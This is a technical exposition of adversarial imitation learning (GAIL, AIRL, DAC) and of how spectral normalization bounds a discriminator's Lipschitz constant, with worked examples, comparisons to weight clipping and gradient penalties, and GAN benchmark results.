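# Spectral normalization of discriminators and reward networks in adversarial imitation learning

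## How adversarial imitation learning turns a discriminator into a reward

Imitation learning is the problem of learning a behaviour from recorded examples. An expert, such as a person steering a robot hand or a program that already walks well, provides demonstrations, which are sequences of states (joint angles and velocities, say), each with the action the expert took there. The learner must use these to produce a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Reinforcement learning normally finds a policy by maximizing a reward, but imitation learning comes with no reward, and writing one by hand is often harder than performing the task.

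Adversarial imitation learning is not given a reward, so it derives one from a classifier. A neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on a reward computed from the network's output. This reward is high where the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's. The policy therefore depends on the exact shape of the function the discriminator learns, including in regions where it had no training examples. Spectral normalization, which divides each of the network's weight matrices by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, is one way to control that shape.

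### Why copying the expert's actions goes wrong

Behavioral cloning is the obvious approach to imitation, and it needs no discriminator. It fits the policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as labels. But a policy's actions determine its later inputs. For example, a cloned driving policy that turns slightly too late ends up at an angle to the road that no demonstration contains, where its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

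Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the size of the effect. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi_E$ with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visits, that an episode lasts $T$ steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then the total cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon .$$

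The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of the episode's length. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, isolated mistakes would add about 0.1 to the cost, whereas the bound allows an increase of up to 10.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to run the learner, ask the expert for the correct action in each state the learner reaches, and retrain on the enlarged dataset, which requires the expert to stay available. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) addresses the harder case in which the learner has only a fixed set of demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach to that case, infers a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal and then optimizes it. Because this cost function ranks whole trajectories, single-step errors do not compound in the same way, but many of the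 algorithms solve a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the cost. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, takes a single policy step instead of solving that problem.

### One round of GAIL

GAIL aims to match the agent's occupancy measure, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, to the expert's, $\rho_E(s,a)$. An occupancy measure is roughly how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Policies and valid occupancy measures correspond one to one, so an agent that matches $\rho_E$ everywhere has recovered the expert's policy. However, a finite set of demonstrations omits most of the pairs the expert could have produced, and matching it exactly would keep the agent from ever visiting them. GAIL therefore uses a discriminator as a softer measure of the difference.

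One round has four steps.

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm records the state-action pairs along the way.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step on a mixture of these pairs and the expert's. For each pair it outputs a logit $f(s,a)$, which can be any real number, and $D = \operatorname{sigmoid}(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns the logit into a probability that the pair came from the expert. The loss is cross-entropy: $-\log D$ on expert pairs and $-\log(1-D)$ on agent pairs.
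3. The algorithm computes a reward for every agent pair. In GAIL this is $-\log(1-D)$, so that a pair with $D = 0.1$ earns 0.11, one with $D = 0.5$ earns 0.69, and one with $D = 0.9$ earns 2.30. Later methods use other formulas.
4. The policy takes one step of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of actions followed by high total reward while limiting how far the new policy can move from the old one.

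Then the loop starts again, with fresh agent data and the same discriminator carried over. Put together, the steps look for a saddle point of

$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. (Ho and Ermon left $\lambda$ at zero on every task but one.)

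It helps to see what a perfect discriminator would compute. At a single pair the objective is $\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$D^* = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E + \rho_\pi}, \qquad f^* = \log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}.$$

The ideal logit is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert visits the pair to how often the agent does. A policy that follows the resulting reward shifts towards pairs it visits less often than the expert does. When the two occupancies are equal, $D^*$ is one half wherever they are positive. Ho and Ermon show that minimizing the best discriminator's objective amounts to minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. At a pair that neither the expert nor the agent ever visits, the formula gives zero over zero, so the ideal discriminator is undefined there, although a real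 network still outputs a value.

GAIL worked well with very little expert data. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the larger locomotion tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size they tried, while behavioral cloning never passed 60%. On Reacher, a simple arm task, though, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

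Throughout, $D$ means the probability of "expert", but papers differ on this convention. Ho and Ermon use the reverse, so their $D$ is the probability of "agent" and their policy minimizes $\log D$. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, note the reversal in a footnote and use the expert convention. Some papers mix the two. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, print an objective that makes $D$ large on agent data alongside the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which only makes sense if $D$ is large on expert data. The printed loss and reward of Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, have the same mismatch. Implementing either pair of formulas as printed would reward the agent for looking unlike the expert.

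### AIRL and the off-policy versions

When GAIL's training succeeds, $D$ is one half on everything the expert and agent do, so the reward is the same constant for all of it and only the policy is useful. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) wanted a reward that could be used to train a new policy after the environment had changed. Their method, AIRL, still alternates between training the discriminator and the policy, but it gives the discriminator a structure intended to separate what the expert wants from how the original environment responds. In one test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant", then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the old reward. The ant learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8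 for GAIL's policy transferred without retraining. On ordinary benchmarks, where the environment stays the same, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally. Reusing a reward this way makes the network's behavior outside its training data important, because a new policy in a changed body can easily reach states on which the reward network never trained.

The other line of development aimed to reduce the number of interactions with the environment. GAIL is on-policy, so it learns only from the current policy's data and discards each batch after use. Kostrikov and colleagues note that 200 expert transitions can be enough for most of the standard simulated tasks, yet GAIL may need as many as 25 million transitions from the agent. Their algorithm, DAC, and the very similar SAM, from Blondé and Kalousis's *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018), are off-policy, which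 means they also learn from earlier policies' data. Both store past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them repeatedly. DAC cut the number of interactions by a factor of about ten on average. When Orsini and colleagues later compared four reinforcement learning algorithms inside one imitation framework, the three off-policy ones again needed far fewer interactions than PPO, which is nearly on-policy.

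Replay changes both halves of the loop. The discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of old policies instead of the current one. In principle one could correct for this by weighting each stored pair by how likely the current policy is to produce it, but those weights are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that DAC worked well without them. On the policy side, the algorithm learns a Q-function: the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking an action in a state. GAIL estimates that quantity from complete trajectories of fresh experience. DAC and SAM instead train a network $Q$ towards targets of the form

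$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's action there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. (SAM also uses a version that adds up several rewards before falling back on $Q$.) Each target contains the network's own estimate, so an error at one state can spread to the states that lead to it. The reward term moves too, because the algorithm recomputes it with the latest discriminator whenever it draws a transition from the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues remark that the discriminator overfits easily in this regime. Both DAC and SAM therefore add a gradient penalty, a loss term that pushes the norm of the discriminator's input gradient towards a target at sampled points.

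### A value where a GAN has a gradient

Adversarial imitation learning takes its discriminator from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network turns random noise into an image, and a discriminator scores how real the image looks. Every operation from the generator's weights to the score is differentiable, so training can pass the discriminator's gradient back through the image to the generator. This gradient gives a direction of improvement for each pixel.

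GAIL cannot backpropagate from the discriminator's output to the policy's weights. The policy samples its actions randomly, which is enough to break the chain of derivatives, as Blondé and Kalousis point out, and the algorithm does not have the environment's equations. GAIL therefore treats the discriminator's output as a numerical reward, as if it came from the environment. It can find out which actions are better only by trying several and comparing their total rewards.

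Arguments about smoothness in GANs therefore may not hold for GAIL. If a GAN discriminator is flat around a generated image, the generator gets no gradient from that image. A GAIL reward can be locally flat at every point the agent visits and still be informative, provided that it is higher at some of those points than at others.

Off-policy methods fall between the two. SAM and DAC improve the policy by following the gradient of the learned Q-function with respect to the action, so slopes matter again, though they are the Q-function's slopes rather than the reward's. SAM's deterministic policy could in principle also follow the discriminator's gradient with respect to the action directly. According to Blondé and colleagues, SAM leaves that gradient out because it reflects only the immediate reward, whereas the Q-function accounts for long-term return.

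### The step

A one-dimensional example shows how a good classifier can make a bad reward. Let a number $x$ represent the state-action pair. The agent's data are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and the expert's between 2 and 3, with no data anywhere else.

Any function $f$ that is negative on the agent's points and positive on the expert's classifies them all correctly. Doubling $f$ then lowers the cross-entropy loss further, and so does doubling it again. Nothing in the loss ever calls a halt, so an unconstrained discriminator can keep getting steeper for as long as training goes on. Suppose that at some moment it has reached

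$$f(x) = 5\tanh\big(100\,(x-1.5)\big).$$

This is a near-vertical step at 1.5, from a plateau at −5 to a plateau at +5. (Tanh units, which Ho and Ermon used in their discriminator, level off the same way.) It classifies every data point correctly with more than 99% confidence, but as a reward it gives the agent almost no useful guidance. GAIL's formula gives 0.007 at both $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.9$, although at 0.9 the agent is most of the way to the edge of its own data on the expert's side. Every exploratory move earns the same reward unless it carries the agent past 1.5.

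The position of the step is also arbitrary. The loss is the same to eight decimal places whether the step is at 1.1 or 1.9, because no data lie in between, but the reward at $x = 1.5$ is 5.007 in one case and 0.007 in the other. The reward the agent receives there depends on the network's random initialization and the details of its training, not on anything the expert did.

With unlimited data, the problem goes away once the agent's data overlap with the expert's, because $f^*$ is then the logarithm of a ratio of two positive numbers. But with a few hundred expert pairs in a high-dimensional space, hardly any two samples coincide, and a flexible enough network can still separate them one by one. If an expert point sits at 2.50 and an agent point at 2.51, a function that assigns them +5 and −5 fits both but falls by 10 over a distance of 0.01. The reward then has a sharp spike at each demonstration.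 Fu and colleagues ran into overfitting of this general kind when they trained a discriminator on whole trajectories, which gives it far fewer and far larger examples to separate. They blame this overfitting for the method's poor results. On the intact ant, the method scored 460.6, compared with 1358.7 for GAIL.

The Lipschitz constant measures how steep such a function gets. It is the smallest number $K$ such that

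$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le K\,\lVert x-y\rVert \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y.$$

The output changes by at most $K$ times the distance between any two inputs. For a differentiable function on the whole input space, $K$ is the largest norm of its gradient. The step above has $K = 500$, and the neighbouring points at 2.50 and 2.51 require $K$ to be at least 1000.

Now suppose the discriminator must keep $K$ at 1 or below. On the original data, with the gap between 1 and 2, the function with the lowest loss under that limit is the straight line $f(x) = x - 1.5$, at least from 0 to 3. The discriminator is much less confident than before: at the expert's nearest point, $x = 2$, it gives only a 62% probability of "expert". But the reward now climbs from 0.24 at $x = 0.2$ to 0.44 at $x = 0.9$, so small moves towards the expert increase it. The values of $f$ in the gap are also no longer arbitrary.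 To separate the two groups as far as the limit allows, $f$ has to rise by exactly 1 between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, and only a straight line can do that without exceeding the limit.

The point $x = 10$ lies seven units from the nearest data, more than twice the width of the whole dataset. It is an unvisited state, meaning a state or state-action pair far from all the expert and agent data on which the discriminator trained. The cross-entropy loss has no term there, so the straight line could keep rising beyond $x = 3$, level off, or turn back down, all with $K = 1$ and the same loss. An agent that reached $x = 10$ would receive whatever reward the network happened to produce.

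## How spectral normalization bounds a network's slope

Spectral normalization comes from research on GANs that generate images, where discriminators become too steep for much the same reason as in the one-dimensional example above. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, start from the discriminator that would be ideal for a fixed generator. If $q_{\text{data}}(x)$ is the density of real images at $x$ and $p_G(x)$ the density of generated ones, the ideal logit is

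$$f^*(x) = \log q_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_G(x).$$

This is the same log-ratio that GAIL's ideal discriminator computes, with images in place of state-action pairs. Its gradient is

$$\nabla f^*(x) = \frac{\nabla q_{\text{data}}(x)}{q_{\text{data}}(x)} - \frac{\nabla p_G(x)}{p_G(x)}.$$

The gradient has each density in a denominator, and both densities are close to zero over most of the space of possible images, so the gradient can become arbitrarily large. Suppose the data are single numbers, with real ones following a bell curve centred at 1 and generated ones following one centred at 0, both with standard deviation $s$. The ideal logit is then a straight line with slope $1/s^2$, which is 1 for $s = 1$, 100 for $s = 0.1$ and 10,000 for $s = 0.01$. If the two distributions do not overlap at all, some discriminator separates them perfectly, and the generator stops learning because that discriminator's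 output is flat around the samples.

Miyato and colleagues therefore look for the best discriminator among functions whose Lipschitz constant is at most some $K$. This limit is difficult to enforce on a network with many thousands of weights, and researchers had already tried two ways to impose it.

### Weight clipping and the gradient penalty

Both came out of work on the Wasserstein GAN, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its discriminator has no sigmoid and learns to make its average output on real images exceed its average output on generated images by as much as possible. Multiplying the output by ten would make this difference ten times larger, so the difference has no maximum without a limit on the slope, called a Lipschitz constraint. When the limit is 1, the maximum is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution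 into the other.

Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping, which forces every entry of every weight matrix to lie between $-c$ and $c$. (Miyato and colleagues set $c$ to 0.01 when they tested it.) This limits the slope, but it also steers the network towards matrices that carry little information. A 100-by-100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01 preserves the length of a vector whose entries are all equal, and no matrix of that size clipped at 0.01 can lengthen any vector. But all its rows are identical, so the next layer receives only the sum of the inputs, copied a hundred times. A diagonal matrix with 0.01 along the diagonal passes on all hundred inputs separately, at a hundredth of their size. Training favours the first kind of matrix because it favours large differences in the output.

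Miyato and colleagues found the same fault in weight normalization, which scales each row of a matrix to a fixed length. When they examined trained discriminators, the clipped and weight-normalized matrices in the first five layers had a few large singular values and many small ones, which meant the discriminators relied on a few features to classify images.

The gradient penalty, from Gulrajani and colleagues (2017), leaves the weights alone and adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

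$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\Big[\big(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} f(\hat{x}) \rVert - 1\big)^2\Big], \qquad \hat{x} = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde{x}.$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $\tilde{x}$ is a generated one, and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so $\hat{x}$ lies on the line between them. The weight $\lambda$ is usually 10. The term is zero when the slope at $\hat{x}$ is exactly 1 and grows as the slope departs from 1 in either direction, so it also discourages flat regions. DAC and SAM both use a penalty of this kind. Its main drawback is the added computing time, because differentiating the norm of a gradient takes an extra forward and backward pass through the network.

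### The bound, layer by layer

A fully connected network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix and add a bias, and activation functions, which act on each number separately. Spectral normalization limits how much each step can stretch distances, and the product of these limits bounds how much the whole network can stretch them.

A linear layer computes $Wh + b$. For two inputs $h$ and $h'$ the bias cancels, and the outputs differ by $W(h-h')$. The most by which $W$ can stretch any vector is its spectral norm,

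$$\sigma(W) = \max_{h \neq 0} \frac{\lVert Wh \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

which equals its largest singular value. The Lipschitz constant of the layer is therefore exactly $\sigma(W)$. The ReLU activation replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others as they are. This can bring two numbers closer together but can never move them apart, so its constant is 1. The same is true of tanh and of the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them.

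Now suppose that one step has constant 3 and the next has constant 2. Two inputs at distance $d$ are at most $3d$ apart after the first step and at most $6d$ apart after the second. For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \ldots, W_L$, then,

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \;\le\; \sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_L),$$

where $\operatorname{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the logit. Spectral normalization replaces each $W$ by $W/\sigma(W)$. Every factor on the right becomes 1, and so does the product, so the logit can never change by more than the distance between two inputs.

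That limit of 1 depends on the units of the input. If a joint angle is given in degrees instead of radians, the same constraint allows a slope 57 times steeper with respect to the actual motion. Multiplying the output by $K$ changes the limit to $K$. It hardly matters which layer gets the factor. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020) prove in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network without biases by any positive constants whose product is 1 leaves the function unchanged. Miyato and colleagues also tried a version in which each layer learns its own multiplier. The multipliers can grow during training, so this version no longer guarantees the limit, and they used a gradient penalty to control the slope.

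The optimizer never sees the constraint as such. It updates the raw matrix $W$, the forward pass uses $\bar{W} = W/\sigma(W)$, and the gradient flows back through the division. Miyato and colleagues work out what the optimizer receives for a training objective $V$:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial W} = \frac{1}{\sigma(W)}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\delta h^{\top}\big] - \kappa\, u_1 v_1^{\top}\Big), \qquad \kappa = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^{\top}\bar{W}h\big].$$

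The averages are over the current batch of data, $h$ is the layer's input, and $\delta$ is the derivative of the objective with respect to the layer's output. The first term is the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights. The vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the singular vectors for the largest singular value, so the second term acts on the direction in which the layer stretches its input most. $\kappa$ is positive when a larger output would raise the objective, and the second term then counteracts further growth in that direction.

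The gradient also has no component along $W$, because doubling every entry of $W$ doubles $\sigma(W)$ and so leaves the network's output unchanged. The discriminator can therefore no longer lower its loss by doubling $f$.

### Estimating the spectral norm

Miyato and colleagues use power iteration, a standard method that finds only a matrix's largest singular value, because a full singular value decomposition of every weight matrix at every update would be slow. For each matrix they store a vector $u$, which is random at the start of training, and at each update they do the following.

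1. Compute $v = W^{\top}u$ and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute $u = Wv$ and scale it to length 1.
3. Take $\hat{\sigma} = u^{\top}Wv$ as the estimate of the spectral norm, and use $W/\hat{\sigma}$ in the forward pass.
4. Update $W$, and keep $u$ as the starting point for next time.

Each round multiplies the part of $u$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. Repeated rounds therefore turn $u$ toward the direction with the largest singular value, and they do so faster when the second-largest value is much smaller. A single training update changes $W$ only slightly, so the stored $u$ is already close to that direction when the next update begins. Miyato and colleagues found that one round per update was enough.

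A small matrix shows the size of the error. Let $W_1$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, whose spectral norm is 3, and start from $u = (1,1)$. Multiplying $u$ by $W_1$ gives $(3,1)$, which scales to the unit vector $v = (0.949, 0.316)$. Multiplying $v$ by $W_1$ gives $(2.846, 0.316)$, whose length, 2.86, is the estimate of the spectral norm. Dividing $W_1$ by 2.86 instead of 3 leaves a matrix whose spectral norm is about 1.05. A second round brings the estimate to 2.998 and the spectral norm of the scaled matrix to 1.0006.

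The estimate is never too high, because $W$ cannot stretch a vector of length 1 beyond $\sigma(W)$, so the normalized matrix never has a norm below 1. In the discriminators that Miyato and colleagues trained, the layers' norms stayed between about 1 and 1.05, except early in training, when the sixth and seventh convolutional layers were off by more than 0.1. (The match with the example is a coincidence, since the example starts from an arbitrary vector and theirs had been updated thousands of times.) These small excesses multiply across layers, so seven layers with norms of 1.05 allow a slope of about 1.4 rather than 1.

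### How far the true slope falls below the bound

The product of the spectral norms is only an upper limit. To see how much it can overstate the slope, let a ReLU and then a second layer, with the single row $W_2 = (1,2)$, follow the $W_1$ above. The spectral norm of $W_2$ is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, so the bound for the unnormalized network is $3 \times 2.24 \approx 6.7$. The network itself computes

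$$f(x) = \max(0, 3x_1) + 2\max(0, x_2).$$

The network is steepest where both terms are active. The gradient there is $(3,2)$, with length $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$, a little over half the bound. The first layer stretches most along the first axis, but the second layer responds most to inputs in the direction $(1,2)$, which is closer to the second axis, so no input is stretched as much as possible by both layers. After exact normalization, the bound is 1, but the network's maximum slope is only 0.54.

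The gap can grow very large in deeper networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on a problem with two-dimensional inputs, where a fine grid search comes very close to the true Lipschitz constant. With 4 layers, the product of spectral norms was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6; with 10 layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17.1. They attribute the gap to the misalignment seen in the small example. They calculate that in an idealized case, with random directions and one dominant singular value per matrix, each activation layer makes the product too large by a further factor of about $\pi$. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million. Their tighter method, which analyses neighbouring layers in pairs, lowered the bound to 5.5 million, but nobody knows how close that is to the true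 constant.

Scaman and Virmaux's networks were trained without a constraint. Dividing each matrix in the ten-layer network by its norm after training would leave a slope of less than a thousandth. A network trained under a constraint from the beginning can keep a much larger slope, because its layers can adapt to one another. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) trained a ReLU network on images of handwritten digits with a slope limit of 10, and observed a slope of about 8 on the training data. However, they used orthonormal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, so there were no weak directions to reduce the slope. Spectral normalization fixes only the largest singular value, so the others can be small.

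Dividing by the network's true Lipschitz constant would be better, but computing it is impractical. In a ReLU network, the slope at a point depends on which units are active there. Twenty units have about a million on-off patterns, and a hundred have about $10^{30}$. Scaman and Virmaux prove that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even with only two layers, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP. Approximating the constant is also hard in the worst case. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tight estimate. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), later results show that approximating the constant of a three-layer ReLU network within any factor is NP-hard. Spectral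 normalization with $K = 1$ therefore gives an upper bound on the slope, but there is no efficient general way to find how far below it the network's true constant is.

### Functions that a normalized ReLU network cannot represent

The absolute value function $|x|$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it satisfies a limit of $K = 1$. A two-layer ReLU network can compute it as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. The first matrix is a column with entries 1 and −1, the second is a row with entries 1 and 1, and each has spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$. Normalization divides each matrix by $\sqrt{2}$, so the network outputs $|x|/2$ instead.

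More layers narrow this gap but cannot close it. Anil and colleagues consider networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations act on each unit separately, never decrease, and have slope at most 1. They prove that if the gradient of such a network's output has length 1 almost everywhere, the function is linear. The gradient can only keep its length or shrink as it passes back through each layer, so to end with length 1 it must not shrink at any of them. A ReLU that is off blocks the part of the gradient that reaches it, so every ReLU that affects the output would have to be on everywhere, which would make the network linear.

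A discriminator may well need this kind of bend. If the expert's data lie between two groups of agent data, the logit should rise on one side, peak over the expert's data, and fall on the other, like an upside-down $|x|$. A normalized ReLU network with $K = 1$ cannot have slopes of $1$ and $-1$ on the two sides of the peak. Setting $K = 2$ would allow this but would also allow a slope of 2 wherever the function is straight.

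Anil and colleagues measured how this loss of gradient affects a network's fit to cone-shaped functions, scoring a perfect fit as 1. In 128 dimensions, a norm-constrained ReLU network scored 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven. In 512 dimensions, it scored 0.46 and 0.49. Their remedy is an activation called GroupSort, which sorts a layer's outputs within groups. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it loses no gradient, and the version that sorts a whole layer at once scored 1.00 in every case.

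The choice of weight constraint also mattered. Networks were used to estimate the Wasserstein distance between digit images and a GAN's imitations. Every network underestimates this distance, so a higher estimate is better. ReLU networks reached 0.95 with spectral normalization and 1.40 with orthonormal matrices, while the best GroupSort networks with orthonormal matrices reached 2.31. However, a tighter estimate of the distance does not necessarily produce better images or a better learned reward.

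### Convolutions and self-attention

The layerwise bound applies directly to fully connected networks, which are the usual choice when the input is a list of joint angles and velocities. Discriminators that take images as input generally use convolutional layers, which slide a small kernel of weights across the image. A convolution is linear, so it has a spectral norm, but the matrix for the whole operation is very large. Miyato and colleagues instead rearrange the kernel into a smaller matrix, with one row for each output channel and one column for each combination of input channel and kernel position, and divide the weights by that matrix's spectral norm.

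The two norms can differ considerably. A 3 by 3 kernel with one input channel, one output channel and every weight equal to 1/3 becomes a single row of nine weights when rearranged. That row has Euclidean norm 1, so the shortcut leaves the kernel unchanged. But on a uniformly grey image, the convolution adds nine equal pixels and divides by 3, so away from the edges the output is three times as bright as the input. This happens because neighbouring positions of the kernel overlap and count the same pixel repeatedly. The true norm can be up to 3 times the norm of the rearranged matrix for a 3 by 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, and up to 2 times for a 4 by 4 kernel that moves two pixels at a time.

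The standard discriminator in Miyato and colleagues' experiments has four layers of the first type and three of the second, so multiplying the factors bounds its slope at $3^4 \times 2^3 = 648$. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the true norm differs by a fixed constant. The actual slope is probably far below 648, for the same reasons that any product of norms is a loose bound, but the theory does not guarantee a limit of 1 for these networks.

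Lin and colleagues found that, without extra tuning, GANs trained worse with the exact norm than with the shortcut. They attribute this to vanishing gradients. The result weakens the case that spectral normalization succeeded on images because it limited the discriminator's slope to 1, since the version that succeeded did not guarantee that limit.

For some layers, normalizing the weights cannot bound the slope. One is standard dot-product self-attention, the central component of the transformer. A designer might choose a transformer for a discriminator that reads whole trajectories. Self-attention replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements, and computes the weights from products of pairs of elements. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that self-attention of this kind has no finite Lipschitz constant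 when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A sequence of three numbers, $0$, $-s$ and $s$, illustrates their argument when all the layer's weights equal 1. The element at 0 has a product of zero with all three, so its output is the plain average. If it increases slightly above 0, its product with $s$ becomes positive and its product with $-s$ becomes negative, so the average moves towards $s$. It moves faster when the other two elements are further apart. The slope at 0 is $(2s^2+1)/3$, which is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. The weights are 1 in every case, so dividing them by their spectral norm does not change the slope.

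If the inputs have a known range, a finite constant exists, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the bound grows with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Kim and colleagues compute the attention weights from squared distances instead of products. Their version has a finite constant for inputs of any size, provided that both elements of a pair go through the same weight matrix before they are compared, though the bound still grows with sequence length.

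### Sampled points and the whole input space

Miyato and colleagues mainly contrast constraints on the function itself with constraints at data points, such as the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty measures the slope only at points between real and generated images. In the one-dimensional example, these points all lie between 0 and 3, so the discriminator could be arbitrarily steep at $x = 10$ without incurring any penalty. The sampled region also moves as the generator improves, so the penalty may later stop constraining a region that it kept smooth early in training. Miyato and colleagues suspect that this shift makes the penalty's effect unstable, and they saw the penalty fail at high learning rates.

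Spectral normalization acts on the weights, which are the same for every input, so its bound on the slope holds everywhere. With $K = 1$, the logits at $x = 3$ and $x = 10$ can differ by at most 7, whether or not any data lie nearby.

Miyato and colleagues concede that the penalty has advantages. It measures the slope of the whole function rather than the norms of separate layers, so mismatched layers do not reduce the slope the network can reach. It also works with unchanged convolutions and self-attention, because it needs only a gradient. Apart from the choice of points, its weakness is that it is one term in a loss, so training can leave some penalty in place if that improves classification. Even a penalty of zero on every sampled point would not rule out a steep stretch between them. Because the two methods work so differently, Miyato and colleagues suggest that they might complement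 each other.

### What the GAN experiments found

Miyato and colleagues compared the methods on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) and STL-10 (48 by 48). They measured image quality in two ways, both using a pretrained image classifier. The Inception score is high when the classifier confidently assigns each generated image to one category and the images together cover many categories. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of the classifier's internal features on generated and real images, and lower is better.

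Miyato and colleagues trained networks with each method under six optimizer settings. Three came from earlier papers, with learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.0002, and three used a higher rate of 0.001 with various momentum parameters. They updated the discriminator either one or five times for each generator update. The table gives the best results for their standard convolutional networks after 100,000 generator updates. Orthonormal regularization is a loss term that pushes all the singular values of each matrix towards 1.

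| Method | Inception score, CIFAR-10 | Inception score, STL-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 7.57 | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 6.68 | 8.42 | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Standard GAN with gradient penalty | 6.93 | – | 37.7 | – |
| Orthonormal regularization | 7.40 | 8.56 | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalization | 7.42 | 8.28 | 29.3 | 53.1 |
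| Real images | 11.24 | 26.08 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

Spectral normalization clearly beat weight clipping. It also clearly beat the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10, but on STL-10 its Inception score was slightly lower and its FID slightly better. Orthonormal regularization matched spectral normalization on CIFAR-10 and beat it on STL-10. After twice as many updates on STL-10, the two had almost the same Inception score, but orthonormal regularization still had the better FID, 44.2 against 47.5. With a larger residual network and a different loss, spectral normalization beat orthonormal regularization on both datasets and both measures. On CIFAR-10, for example, its FID was 21.7 against 23.8.

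The stronger argument for spectral normalization was that it worked across different settings. It gave reasonable results in all six, while the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty failed to produce good images at the high learning rates, and orthonormal regularization did badly on STL-10 in one of the three aggressive settings. Miyato and colleagues also widened the discriminator's layers, and found that orthonormal regularization got worse as the last layer grew while spectral normalization did not. They suspect that forcing every singular value to 1 makes the discriminator use features it should discard. Anil and colleagues preferred orthonormal matrices, but they had a different aim, which was to build a network that could approximate any function within the limit.

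On ImageNet, with a thousand categories and images of 128 by 128 pixels, GANs without normalization collapsed early in training. GANs with orthonormal regularization stopped improving after about 20,000 updates, while those with spectral normalization continued to improve.

Spectral normalization also added little training time. On CIFAR-10 it took 10 to 20% longer than weight normalization and much less time than the gradient penalty. On the larger STL-10 images, it took almost the same time as a GAN with no normalization, because the time power iteration takes depends on the size of the weight matrices, not the images. Miyato and colleagues also improved a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty by adding the version of spectral normalization with learned multipliers, which lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 40.1 to 32.0.

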